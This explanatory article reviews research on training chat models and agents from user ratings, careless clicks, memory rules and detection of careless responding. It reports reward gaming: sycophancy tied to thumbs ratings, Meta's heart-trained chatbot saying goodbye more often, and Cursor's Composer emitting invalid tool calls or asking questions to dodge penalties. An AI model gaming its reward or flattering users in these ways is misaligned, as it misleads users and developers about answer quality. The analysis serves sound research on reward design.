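The main reward came from paid annotators, who compared answers. The team also trained separate models to predict whether users would respond to an answer with a thumbs-up, thumbs-down, heart or comment, or continue the conversation within ten minutes. The predictions for continuing and for thumbs-up looked promising, and in a small study they mostly agreed with the annotators' reward model about which versions were better. Nie, Guan and colleagues still judged the user signals unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning because they had found four faults in them.

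Users tend not to rate a clarifying question at the start of a conversation, but they do react to the concrete answer that follows. A model trained on these ratings therefore scores long answers above clarifying questions, even when the question made the good answer possible.

Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and good wishes, so the model learns to score flattery highly. Nie, Guan and colleagues connect this to ChatGPT's sycophancy.

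The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs a lot between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model can predict ratings from the use alone, ignoring the quality of the answer. Suppose users approve 90% of the role-play answers they rate and 60% of the images, with equally many ratings of each. If one approved and one disapproved answer are picked at random, a model that scores answers only by use gives the approved one a higher score 48% of the time and gives both the same score 44% of the time. If each tie counts as half a success, the model is right 70% of the time. But it is useless for choosing between two answers to the same request, because it scores them equally. In reinforcement learning, it could do harm by rewarding a chatbot for steering conversations towards role-play.

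Finally, the predictions depended too much on the user's mood in earlier turns. If a user had been delighted for ten messages, the model predicted approval of the eleventh, whatever it contained.

All four faults can arise even when every user reads every answer and rates it honestly, because they come from when people choose to rate and what shortcuts the preference model can use. Careless clicks, such as a polite thumbs-up at the end of a chat, could make some of the faults worse, but the paper doesn't estimate how common such clicks are.

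Scattered disagreement seems to have been a smaller problem in the same project. The team had three annotators judge each of a set of answer pairs from user traffic. It trained one reward model only on pairs where all three agreed, and another on all pairs, using one randomly chosen annotator's verdict for each. On test pairs with unanimous verdicts, both models reached about 71% accuracy, up from 67% before this training. The first model presumably had fewer training pairs, which would have put it at a disadvantage. When the team tested the second model against single random verdicts instead, its accuracy rose only from 59.0% to 60.2%. The noisy verdicts were therefore good enough for training but hid most of the improvement when used for testing. Theory predicts this for random errors, whereas the four faults all push in a consistent direction.

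### The failure of version 12

Before each release, the team calculated a win rate, which is how often a reward model prefers the new version's answer to the old version's for the same prompt. Successful versions usually scored between 50% and 65% on user traffic. V12, the twelfth version, scored 70.7% on user traffic but only 43.7% on internal traffic, which comes from people who test the model for Meta. In the live A/B test, V12 raised breadth by just 0.05% and lowered depth by 2.9%. The version before it had raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%.

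Nie, Guan and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Training had pushed the chat model towards kinds of answers on which the reward model's scores were unreliable, so the scores kept rising while users became less engaged. The team now treats a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two kinds of traffic, as a warning. The next three versions stayed within the limit and did better. This is some evidence for being cautious, but three successes can't establish that 65% is the right threshold.

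V12 also used an unusual number of emojis. The developers changed their annotation guidelines and training data afterwards, so the later versions may have benefited from those changes as well as from the lower win rates. Emojis alone are a poor explanation for V12's failure, because V11 also used them heavily and was one of the most successful versions.

In a separate experiment, the team removed all emojis from the answers before the reward model scored them, so emojis couldn't directly earn any reward. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team attributed the rise to the chat model copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation, a habit that training amplifies. A developer who saw only the rising number might well have assumed that users were rewarding emojis.

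Because of the four faults and V12's failure, the team keeps user signals out of reinforcement learning. It still uses its predictions of whether a user will continue or give a thumbs-up as additional scores when it selects training examples. A model writes several answers to a real user's prompt, the scores rank them, and the best answer becomes a training example if its score is high enough. An error in the thumbs score does limited damage because it can only change which of these answers the model learns from.

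This protection weakens when a developer repeats the selection many times. At Meta, Han and colleagues also trained their chat model by selecting the best of several answers, in their case four, but they did this over about 10,000 steps and the model ended up producing the repeated goodbyes. The important difference is probably how far the selection can push the model before someone checks the result.

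### Hearts that predicted more hearts

The work on hearts is also the best evidence that a model trained on user reactions can be useful. Han and colleagues took ten past versions of the Meta AI chat model, none of them directly trained to get hearts, and had each answer the same 10,000 prompts. They averaged the classifier's scores for each version and compared each average with the change in the rate of hearts Meta had observed in A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. With only ten versions, the 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end is a strong correlation. A developer could use such a classifier to stop a release that would get fewer hearts.

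But the correlation validates only the forecast of hearts. It would be just as high if many of the hearts were accidental. Suppose three versions receive 0.06, 0.07 and 0.08 sincere hearts per 100 messages, and accidental taps add 0.03 to each, giving observed rates of 0.09, 0.10 and 0.11. About 30% of all hearts are then accidental, but the correlation is unchanged because every version gained the same number. The correlation would also stay the same if every user were half as attentive, as long as all the differences between versions shrank in proportion.

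To argue that hearts reflect satisfaction, Han and colleagues looked at whether new users were still active in their second week. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. The analysis adjusted for how many prompts and images people had requested on the first day. However, people who like chatbots may both leave more hearts and return more often, so these figures don't show that a chatbot that gets more hearts will keep more users.

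The classifier also worked on individual messages from later conversations. Given one message with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. Some of this success could come from recognising the type of conversation, the shortcut that Nie, Guan and colleagues describe, because hearts are most common in companionship, recommendations and personal writing. Han and colleagues tested whether a model trained on separate approvals and disapprovals can learn to compare two answers to the same prompt. On a public dataset, it was only 3% less accurate than a model trained on pairs. But they had built the separate ratings by keeping one answer at random from each pair, so no subject had a higher approval rate than another, and the test left out the shortcut that makes real ratings hard to learn from.

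Predictions based on past versions can also go out of date. In the CharacterFlywheel project, a reward model trained on annotators' choices up to September 2024 correctly predicted 72.5% of the September choices, but only 57.2% of the October batch. Hearts may be more stable than annotators' choices, and the two products differ, but this drop is a reason to keep checking the forecast against new A/B tests.

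When Han and colleagues trained the chat model to score well on hearts, the hearts did increase, but other things changed with them:

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

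Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one case, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting. The tone became more cheerful. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The classifier was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so more hearts didn't mean more accurate information.

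Han and colleagues considered the middle version a healthy balance and saw no obvious exploitation of the reward in it. That judgment seems generous, since this version already said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline. Its gain in hearts is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 19%.

Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the team assigned users to versions at random but analysed each prompt as if it were independent. At the baseline rate of 0.1%, a million prompts yield about 1,000 hearts, so the 9.7% gain amounts to roughly 100 extra ones. A user who left ten hearts in a minute would count as ten separate pieces of evidence, just as 15 bored clicks counted as 15 judgments for the short-answers assistant.

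Still, this experiment is much better evidence of cause than the GPT-4o update. The three versions were trained the same way except for the weight on hearts, so apart from chance differences between training runs, that weight must explain the extra goodbyes and the missing questions.

### Coding assistants that train on accepted suggestions

Programmers who use Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, rate its suggestions by accepting them or not. Its Tab feature predicts the next edit and shows it if the model is confident enough, and the user presses the Tab key to accept it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains how the company trains on these decisions. The feature handles over 400 million requests a day, and releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

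In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Training therefore favours showing a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. (The real reward also takes the size of the suggestion into account.)

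Careless use would shift this threshold. If users accept 10% of suggestions by reflex and judge the rest, a suggestion they would want only 17% of the time reaches an acceptance rate of 25%, because $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.17 \approx 0.25$. If they type past 30% of suggestions without noticing them, they must want a suggestion 36% of the time for it to reach the same rate. Reflex acceptance would thus make the editor show suggestions more often, and inattention would make it show them less often. Cursor reports neither share. Reflex acceptance is probably less common than reflex thumbs-up, since a programmer who accepts bad code has to remove it.

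The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, users accepted about as many suggestions per request as before and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore. This looks like a real improvement, although acceptance was both the training target and the measure of success.

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands for users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, which Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026, describes a system that turns users' responses into rewards and can release a new version every five hours if it passes a set of tests. In A/B tests, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The authors say the training signal is noisy and they need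 large batches of data to see progress. Large batches also limit one bored user's influence on the shared model.

They don't protect against an error in how the developers calculate the reward, and Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report two. Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, which have to follow a fixed format. At first, the developers threw away any example with an invalid call. Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure scores -1. On a task with a 30% chance of success, a proper attempt then scores $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$ on average, while a discarded example can't lower the model's score. Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

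The other error concerned clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty by not writing code. Training therefore favoured asking a question over making a risky edit. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until the team noticed the drop in its monitoring and changed the reward.

Clarifying questions became more common at Cursor, while follow-up questions became rarer at Meta after training on hearts. At Cursor, asking a question let the model avoid a possible penalty, while at Meta, asking one probably meant missing a possible heart. The changes therefore don't show that programmers like questions or that Meta's users dislike them. In both cases, how training treats answers that get no feedback matters as much as the feedback itself.

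Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that real users make it harder for a model to exploit its reward, since people who need working code will notice when they don't get it. This is plausible for programming, where bad results soon become obvious. But the argument depends on the reward reflecting what users want, as the authors acknowledge. ChatGPT users who were flattered had less reason to complain, and their approval in the A/B test helped get the update released.

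### Separating careless clicks from other causes

Random clicks spread evenly over all answers can't explain the goodbyes at Meta, because they would reward a goodbye no more often than any other message. Something must have favoured farewells in particular, perhaps a sincere liking for warm endings or a habit of tapping the heart when leaving a conversation.

Messages containing "bye" received hearts twice as often as others, at a rate of roughly 0.2% instead of 0.1%. Users may like these messages twice as much, or they may like them no more than others and give half of the hearts by reflex. The classifier is trained on the same data in either case and learns the same rule, so neither its accuracy nor the chatbot's later behaviour can show which explanation is right.

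When an update includes several changes, an A/B test can show that the update as a whole changed users' behaviour, because users are assigned to versions at random, but it can't show which change was responsible. Three changes allow eight possible versions, including one with no changes. Testing each change alone and then all three together leaves out the three versions with two changes, where an interaction might first appear. Training every combination would be expensive for large models. A cheaper first step is to retrain the full update without the thumbs signal. If the sycophancy disappeared, the signal would have been necessary to cause it, even if the other changes were necessary too.

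That still wouldn't show whether the thumbs were careless. To find out, the developer would have to separate the ratings by how people gave them. Meta, for example, could identify hearts given too quickly for anyone to have read the message, then train one version of the model without them and another without an equal number of other hearts on similar messages. If only the first version said goodbye less often, careless hearts would be a likely cause. If both said goodbye equally often, the habit would more likely come from users who had read the message and liked it. OpenAI, Meta and Cursor report no such comparison.

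## Inspecting what a system has learned from ratings

Retraining a model without a suspicious set of ratings is expensive, and the developer first has to know which ratings to suspect. Some systems are easier to check because they store what they have learned as sentences a person can read. A user who found "prefers long answers" in an assistant's memory could delete it. A list of learned rules might also have helped OpenAI's testers, some of whom had only a vague impression that the new GPT-4o was slightly off.

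### Writing a rule from one bit of feedback

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) studied an agent that writes its own rules from very little feedback. The agent handles customers' requests in the banking part of the τ-bench benchmark, which has 97 tasks, a simulated customer and about 700 policy documents to search. A task counts as solved if the bank's database ends up in the right state. The agent's language model never changes, and everything the agent learns is stored in Spark, a memory system from the researchers' own company.

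In the version closest to a thumbs rating, the agent learns only whether the outcome was right or wrong. After the conversation, it uses this verdict to review what happened. If the outcome was right, it writes a sentence of the form "WHEN this situation THEN this action" and titles it "VERIFIED RULE". If the outcome was wrong, it writes down what to avoid in that situation and is told not to guess what would have worked. Spark then rejects harmful or worthless entries and merges duplicates into the existing entry as supporting evidence. In later tasks, the agent searches this memory and must follow any verified rule it finds or explain why the rule doesn't apply.

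In another version, the agent also sees the correct sequence of actions after each failure. Every task ran four times:

| Model and feedback | Attempts that succeeded | Tasks solved at least once | Successes repeated on the next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4% | 13 of 97 | 61% |
| Mistral Large, right or wrong | 10.3% | 16 of 97 | 88% |
| Mistral Large, correct solution | 17.0% | 32 of 97 | 65% |
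| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8% | 40 of 97 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, correct solution | 39.7% | 62 of 97 | 83% |

The gain from one bit of feedback is small and uncertain (3.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 7.2), and the researchers ran each version only once. Still, a single verdict per task seems enough to build a useful memory, at least when the verdict is always correct.

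The feedback here was always correct, because a program compared the database with the right answer. Tablan and colleagues leave noisy feedback to other functions of Spark, such as ranking rules by trustworthiness, but don't test those functions. Wrong verdicts could do a lot of damage because the agent fails most of its tasks. Suppose users confirm every success but also give a thumbs-up by reflex to 10% of the failures. In 1,000 attempts by Mistral Large without memory, 64 successes and about 94 failures would each produce a "verified" rule, so 59% of these rules would come from failed attempts. For Claude Sonnet 5, which fails less often, the share would be 23%.

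Such a rule would also be hard to correct. The agent's instructions forbid it to contradict or weaken a verified rule, so it can only save a separate note when later experience conflicts with one. Spark's automatic routines for resolving conflicts might eventually catch the error, but other agents could use the rule in the meantime. Wrong rules would presumably carry over between agents, as useful ones evidently do. Mistral Large's success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9% when it read the memory that Claude Sonnet 5 had built.

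### Notes about one user

Liang and colleagues built agents that write notes about a user's tastes instead of rules about tasks. The full version asks questions before acting and takes corrections afterwards. After the simulated users' tastes changed and the agent received corrections, it succeeded at 68.8% of household tasks and 70.3% of shopping tasks, compared with 44.8% and 27.0% for an agent without memory.

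They also prove that, for unambiguous requests, an agent that learns from its first error after each change in the user's taste makes at most one mistake per change. The proof assumes that the user corrects every error accurately. The agent would treat a careless correction as another change in taste, and the next accurate correction would undo it. But a user who reacts to only 4% of answers would let an average of 24 wrong ones pass before correcting one.

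The paper acknowledges that the agents don't handle inconsistent or mistaken feedback, and suggests that future agents should detect conflicts and ask the user about them. In the current design, a conflict easily disappears when the agent merges similar notes, because the language model merging them has to write a single summary "without redundancy". This also removes the repetition that distinguishes a well-supported preference from a passing remark, so a taste that someone confirmed fifty times can end up recorded the same way as one they mentioned once.

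Details can also get lost. In one example, the agent worked from a summary saying that a user named Avery liked herbal tea, but iced tea when thirsty. After Avery said they were switching from herbal tea to coffee, the summary for the same kind of request mentioned only coffee. The preference for iced tea when thirsty may still have been in memory, because the agent sees only a selection of its notes.

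### Deciding how far a lesson should reach

Even a correct lesson can do harm if the system applies it too widely. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by sorting feedback before a model learns from it. Their method changes the model's weights instead of producing a list of rules, but a person can read how the feedback was sorted.

A language model first splits the user's next message into separate points and compares each with the original request. A point counts as a requirement if every valid answer would have to satisfy it, as with a factual correction. It counts as a refinement if it is compatible with the request but optional, such as a wish for a kitchen analogy. Everything else, including unrelated requests and ambiguous remarks, counts as no lesson.

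Requirements change the model's default behaviour through an adapter, a small set of weights added to the original ones. Refinements train a second adapter, which takes the request and a draft answer as input and determines whether to suggest a change. In training, this adapter learns to suggest a refinement only if something in the request or the draft makes it relevant, not just because an earlier user asked for it.

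Li and colleagues trained two models on simulated feedback and tested them on new requests. Ministral3-14B's average score rose from 49.8 to 53.2 and Qwen3-8B's from 49.2 to 55.9. When requirements and refinements both went into the default behaviour, the scores reached only 51.1 and 52.3. Learning when to leave a draft unchanged mattered even more on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Ministral's score rose from 65.9 to 69.7 after training on real conversations, but fell to 57.6 when the second adapter was trained only on examples where it should change the draft.

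Real feedback was much less useful than simulated feedback. A separate language model judged 97.0% of the simulated comments relevant, specific and clear enough to act on, but only 50.4% of the real ones. It also checked samples of the method's labels and agreed with 83% to 85% of those for real comments. Of 500 real comments that the method had treated as requirements, the judge considered 22 to contain no lesson.

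The researchers didn't add deliberately wrong feedback, but one comparison suggests what happens without sorting. They trained the same models with the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, which learns from the user's whole reply. On real conversations, this lowered Qwen3-8B's IFEval score from 82.6 to 79.8 and Ministral's from 65.9 to 63.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues had found a slight improvement for Qwen3-8B even with randomly selected conversations. The results may differ because of the data or the implementation, since the second team trained only an adapter, but the conflict makes the earlier claim of robustness less certain.

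Under the sorting instructions, a bare thumbs-down counts as no lesson because it doesn't request a change. This would have protected the short-answers assistant from the burst, but the assistant would have learned nothing from the 20 careful ratings either. If the bored user had typed "too short" each time, those comments would probably have counted as refinements.

### How fifteen clicks become a sentence

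A system that wants to learn from bare thumbs has to find a reason for them, and this is where noise can turn into a rule. A language model that has to explain the 15 thumbs-down in the short-answers case could write any of the sentences below. The table shows how many ratings each would predict correctly, if the user was not travelling when giving the earlier ones:

| Possible note | The 15 clicks | The 20 earlier ratings | What the assistant does next |
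|---|---|---|---|
| "Prefers long answers" | 15 | 6 | Writes long answers everywhere |
| "Prefers long answers when travelling" | 15 | 14 | Writes long answers on trips |
| "Taps thumbs-down without reading when bored" | 15 | 14 | Changes nothing |

All three notes fit the clicks perfectly, but the earlier ratings are strong evidence against the first, so a system that checks a new note against the whole log could reject it. The other two each predict 29 of the 35 ratings, and only new information, such as careful ratings from another trip, could distinguish between them.

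The 15 thumbs-down in a row show that something changed, but not whether the user developed a new taste or got bored and stopped reading. If the user had read the answers and still approved 70% of short ones, the probability of this run would be $0.3^{15}$, or about 1 in 70 million. If they had read the answers but now approved only 10% of short ones, it would be $0.9^{15} \approx 0.21$. If they were pressing thumbs-down every time without reading, it would be 1. The run is therefore only about five times as likely under boredom as under a new taste. An assistant that initially considered a new taste five times as likely as boredom would end up considering the two about equally likely.

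If its instructions ask for a lesson, a language model may never consider that the rater was bored. In Tablan and colleagues' system, the agent has to write a rule or a warning after every task. The instructions allow for several causes of failure, such as a wrong action or a missing detail, but not for a wrong verdict. This makes sense when a program checks the outcome. With thumbs ratings, the agent would have to explain every careless click by something in the answer.

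The rule's wording then hides how weak its support is. Under the same instructions, the agent must not add untested conditions to a verified rule, because "hedged rules do not survive the next conversation". This may well be true, since an agent can easily dismiss a rule that begins with "perhaps". But the firm tone then comes from the instructions, whatever the quality of the evidence. A developer could keep the firm sentence and store its support next to it, for example "15 ratings, one session, two minutes; 14 of 20 earlier ratings conflict with the rule".

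Even a count of supporting entries can mislead, because the developer needs to know how many separate occasions support a rule. If each of the 15 clicks produced its own note, Spark would presumably merge the later ones into the first as supporting evidence, although all 15 have the same cause. The summaries in Liang and colleagues' system keep no count at all.

### Turning choices into principles

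Many preference models keep their rules in weights, where nobody can read them directly. A developer can still look for sentences that describe the ratings the model learned from. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, do this for choices between two answers. In constitutional AI, a language model judges answers by a list of written principles, called a constitution. The inverse method starts from the judgments and looks for principles that would reproduce them:

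1. A language model sees one pair of answers and the choice between them, and proposes several principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output". It repeats this for the other pairs.
2. A clustering algorithm groups principles with similar meanings.
3. The method keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, noting whether it favours the first answer, favours the second or isn't relevant. The method compares these verdicts with the original choices.
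5. The method drops principles that don't help to predict the choices, and by default also those that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by the number of right predictions minus the number of wrong ones and keeps the best few.

To check the finished list, Findeis and colleagues gave it to a language model and measured how often the model's judgments matched the original choices. They began with artificial data whose true principles they knew. In one set of 30 pairs, the chosen answers favored cats over dogs, green over blue and lemon over raspberry ice cream. The method often recovered principles close to the true ones.

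They then used human choices from AlpacaEval, a dataset of 648 answer pairs, each judged by four people. They extracted principles from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. With the original choices, GPT-4o judged about as well with the principles as without them, so the developer got a readable list with little loss of accuracy. When the researchers reversed every choice, GPT-4o agreed with 66% of the reversed choices with the principles and 27% without them. With 324 pairs each for extraction and testing, the figures were 61% and 34%.

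Reversing GPT-4o's unaided judgments would have done better, with about 73% and 66%, which shows that the extracted list misses a good deal of what is in the choices. The method can still be useful, because a developer with real data wouldn't know that all the choices were reversed. Findeis and colleagues call the list a "lossy" summary and point out that other lists could fit the same data.

In the reversed test, every choice contradicted what most of the annotators had preferred, yet the method found principles that passed a test on new pairs, because those pairs were reversed too. With careless ratings as well, agreement with held-out choices shows that the principles describe the clicks, but not that they describe what people want. Accuracy on a held-out part of the log couldn't reveal the burst for the same reason.

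The short-answers case works the same way if we turn each of the 35 ratings into a choice between a short and a long answer. In the careful ratings, the short answer wins 14 times and the long one 6 times, so "select the shorter answer" scores $14 - 6 = 8$. After the burst, the long answer has won 21 times and the short one 14 times, so "select the longer answer" scores 7 and "select the shorter answer" scores −7 and drops off the list. Someone reading the new list couldn't tell that the opposite principle would have been on it two minutes earlier.

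If these 35 pairs were part of a dataset of more than 350 pairs, both principles would fall below the 10% limit and neither would appear. The limit keeps out overly specific principles, but it also hides errors that affect a small group of users or a rare type of answer. A developer looking for such errors can extract principles separately for each user and type of answer, or lower the limit.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli, Min and Pierson, 2025) is about the related task of learning interpretable descriptions of preference data. *From Weights to Words* (2026) is about expressing a preference model's inferences in natural language and editing them. With any method, a description can only separate features that vary independently in the data. If all 15 answers in the burst were short and about train times, their ratings would fit "dislikes short answers" and "dislikes answers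 about trains" equally well. In a model with one weight for each feature, those ratings would determine only the sum of the two weights. A total of −2 could mean −2 for shortness and 0 for trains, or the other way round. Ratings of short answers on other subjects would help separate the two, if the system still produces any.

### Removing one session at a time

A developer can test how much a rule depends on a single occasion by removing that occasion and learning the rule again. For this, the system has to keep the original ratings. The audit could go as follows:

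1. For each rule, record which ratings support it and which contradict it, along with the user, the time and the answer.
2. Group each user's ratings into sessions, for example by starting a new session after a break of half an hour.
3. Remove one session, fit the model again from the remaining ratings, and restore the session before removing the next.
4. Give the original system and each refitted one the same set of prompts and compare their answers.

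Suppose the 20 careful ratings in the short-answers case came from ten sessions with two ratings each. For the assistant that counts all ratings equally, the audit gives these estimates of how likely the user is to approve a short answer:

| Ratings removed | Estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 15/37 = 0.41 |
| One careless thumbs-down | 15/36 = 0.42 |
| A careful session with two thumbs-up | 13/35 = 0.37 |
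| A careful session with one of each | 14/35 = 0.40 |
| A careful session with two thumbs-down | 15/35 = 0.43 |
| The whole burst | 15/22 = 0.68 |

Only the removal of the burst moves the estimate across 0.5 and changes what the assistant does. Removing ratings one at a time would have missed the problem, because the other 14 clicks would have kept the estimate low. For the assistant that updates online, the developer would replay the ratings in their original order without the burst, and the estimate would be 0.70 instead of 0.14.

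The difference should also be obvious in the answers. If four in five of the assistant's answers were short before the burst and one in ten were short afterwards, as assumed earlier, the refitted version would give about 16 short answers to 20 test prompts and the current version about 2.

The audit can miss repeated carelessness. If the user had spent another two minutes at the station and given 15 more thumbs-down ratings, the estimate would be $15/52 = 0.29$. Removing either burst would raise it only to 0.41, so neither would appear to matter much. The developer would have to remove both together, perhaps by grouping sessions with a similar pace or run of identical ratings.

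A session can also have a large effect for good reasons. A new user may have rated answers in only one session, so everything the assistant has learned about them comes from that session. Another user may carefully rate 15 answers in one evening because their needs have changed. The developer can use the audit to find which session deserves a closer look, but has to determine separately whether its ratings were careless.

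If a system replaces old written notes with merged ones, deleting the latest note doesn't restore the notes it replaced. The developer has to keep earlier versions or rebuild the memory from the original feedback. A language model may also phrase or merge notes differently each time, so the developer should rebuild the memory several times from the full set of feedback to see how much it varies even when the feedback doesn't change.

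Retraining a large shared model for every session is not feasible, since even one round can take a day or more. A developer could refit only the preference model, which usually takes much less computation, or remove all suspicious sessions together. Either way, the developer needs the same control as in the proposed test of Meta's hearts, which is a version trained with an equal number of ordinary ratings removed.

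### Whether a readable rule drives behaviour

Reading a system's rules is useful only if the system acts on them, and the experiments with stored notes show that it often does. For instance, Liang and colleagues' agents did worse at household tasks with outdated notes than with no notes.

In other cases, a correct rule makes no difference. In the second version of the banking experiment, the agent had to write the correct solution into its memory after every failure, and a program sent back drafts that left out important details. Yet Mistral Large solved only 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without memory. The agent had to decide to search its memory, find the right rule, recognise that it applied and carry it out, and it could fail at any step.

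Models can also act differently on the same principles. In the test with reversed choices, GPT-4o followed the extracted principles well enough to beat its unaided judgments, but GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same lists. The principles are an even weaker guide to the behavior of preference models that keep their rules in weights. Principles from Inverse Constitutional AI describe the choices in the training data, and a model trained on those choices may have learned something else that also fits them.

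A developer can test whether a note such as "prefers long answers" affects the assistant's answers by changing only that note. If the answers become short again after the developer deletes the note, it caused the long answers. If they stay long, another note may contain the same idea, or the habit may come from the model's weights. The developer should repeat the test on several prompts, because a single answer can vary by chance.

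None of the three papers on learning from feedback tests whether users read and correct what a system has stored about them, even though users know best what they like. Tablan and colleagues involve no human in maintaining the memory, Liang and colleagues' simulated users only answer questions and react to results, and Li and colleagues had a language model review the sorting. Wu's participants rarely pointed out that their choice had been switched, and users might approve a wrong note about themselves just as readily.

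A question such as "You prefer long answers, is that right?" invites another careless click. The assistant could instead show a short and a long answer to the same question and ask the user to pick one, randomizing the order so that always clicking the same side wouldn't support the wrong note. A user who chooses the short answer 70% of the time would have an 84% chance of choosing it in at least three of five such comparisons.

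## Tests of methods that detect careless ratings

Removing a session and refitting can show a developer that 15 ratings changed what the assistant learned, but not whether the user read the answers. For that, the developer needs signs of carelessness in the ratings or in how the user gave them. Psychologists have developed many such signs for questionnaires and tested them on people who were careless on purpose. Researchers who work with AI training data have mostly tested their methods on simulated users.

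### Signs of carelessness in surveys

In *Careless responding detection revisited*, Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues (2024) compared 14 indices computed from ordinary answers. One is the average response time, since careless people tend to rush. Others measure long runs of identical answers or inconsistency, such as agreeing that a person is talkative and also that the person is quiet. They also compared these indices with attention checks, which are extra questions with a known right answer. A check can be a bogus statement, such as "I have never used a computer", or an instruction to pick a particular answer.

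In two experiments, Swiss conscripts watched a man introduce himself on video and rated his personality on 60 statements. In two others, people recruited online rated their own personality twice. The researchers told some participants to answer carefully, some to be careless throughout, and some to be careless only in the last third. (They dropped a fifth experiment because the instructions didn't work as intended.) The table gives the probability that an index marks a random careless response set as more suspicious than a random careful one, where 0.50 is chance:

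| Index | Careless throughout | Careless in the last third |
|---|---|---|
| Average response time | 0.85 to 0.92 | chance to 0.69 |
| Longest run of identical answers | chance to 0.70 | chance to 0.59 |
| Agreement between two halves of a scale | 0.84 to 0.93 | 0.77 to 0.86 |
| Three bogus statements | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.62 to 0.66 |
| Eight bogus statements | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Eight instructions | 0.84 | 0.75 |

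The last column is the closest to a burst, because the participants were careful for 40 statements and careless for 20. Average response time did much worse here. If a person spends 5 seconds on each careful answer and 2 on each careless one, the average falls only from 5 seconds to 4, and many careful people are that fast. Goldammer and colleagues suggest that the times of individual answers might work better.

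*Understanding when mixture models effectively identify careless responding* (2026) notes that each index detects only one kind of carelessness, so researchers usually recommend combining several. In the first conscript experiment, Goldammer and colleagues caught 73% of the fully careless people by combining all the indices, but only 47% by using the bogus statements, with 5% of careful people wrongly flagged in each case. In the online experiments, the combination caught every fully careless response set. It would probably miss some elsewhere, since the researchers appear to have fitted it to the same people they tested it on.

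Even a good detector flags many careful users if carelessness is rare. Suppose 2% of 1,000 users are careless. A detector that catches 73% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag about 15 careless users and 49 careful ones.

Long runs of identical answers were a poor sign of carelessness in these experiments, but they may be more useful in a product. The careless raters had been told to avoid getting caught, and a long run is easy to spot, while a bored user has no reason to hide their carelessness. In *More than just noise* (2026), the longest run averaged 15.2 answers among respondents who had failed an attention check and 9.3 among the rest.

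It is hard to say how long a run must be to count as suspicious. *Using heterogeneous sources of data and interpretability of prediction models* (2023) mentions a proposal to flag runs of more than seven, but also the view that no cutoff is easy to justify. A cutoff of seven would have flagged many attentive people in the study above. For thumbs ratings, the cutoff should depend on how often the user gives each rating. Someone who approves 70% of answers has a 6% chance of giving eight thumbs-up in a row, but only about a 1 in 15,000 chance of giving eight thumbs-down.

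### Which signs a product can use

A product can log response times and long runs of identical ratings without changing anything for the user. Consistency is harder to measure than in a questionnaire, which asks about the same trait many times, because chatbot users rarely rate two answers that are nearly the same. The developer can instead predict each rating from other ratings and count how often the user's ratings differ from the predictions.

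Attention checks would annoy people, because a company would have to give them bad answers on purpose. The closest equivalent to a bogus statement is an obviously broken answer, which a careful user should give a thumbs-down. This check wouldn't detect someone who always presses thumbs-down unless the company also mixed in obviously good answers.

### Why a fast rating may still be a careful one

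Some research on preference learning interprets speed quite differently and takes a fast choice as a sign of a strong preference. The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person gathers noisy evidence for two options until the total for one of them reaches a threshold. Let $v$ be the rate at which evidence builds up for the option the person likes better, and $a$ the threshold. If the noise has a variance of 1 per second, then

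$$P(\text{picks the better-liked option}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}}, \qquad \text{average time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

With a threshold of 2, a person with a strong preference ($v = 1$) picks the option they like 98% of the time and takes 1.9 seconds on average. A person with a weak preference ($v = 0.1$) picks it 60% of the time and takes 3.9 seconds. So if both are paying attention, the faster choice is more reliable.

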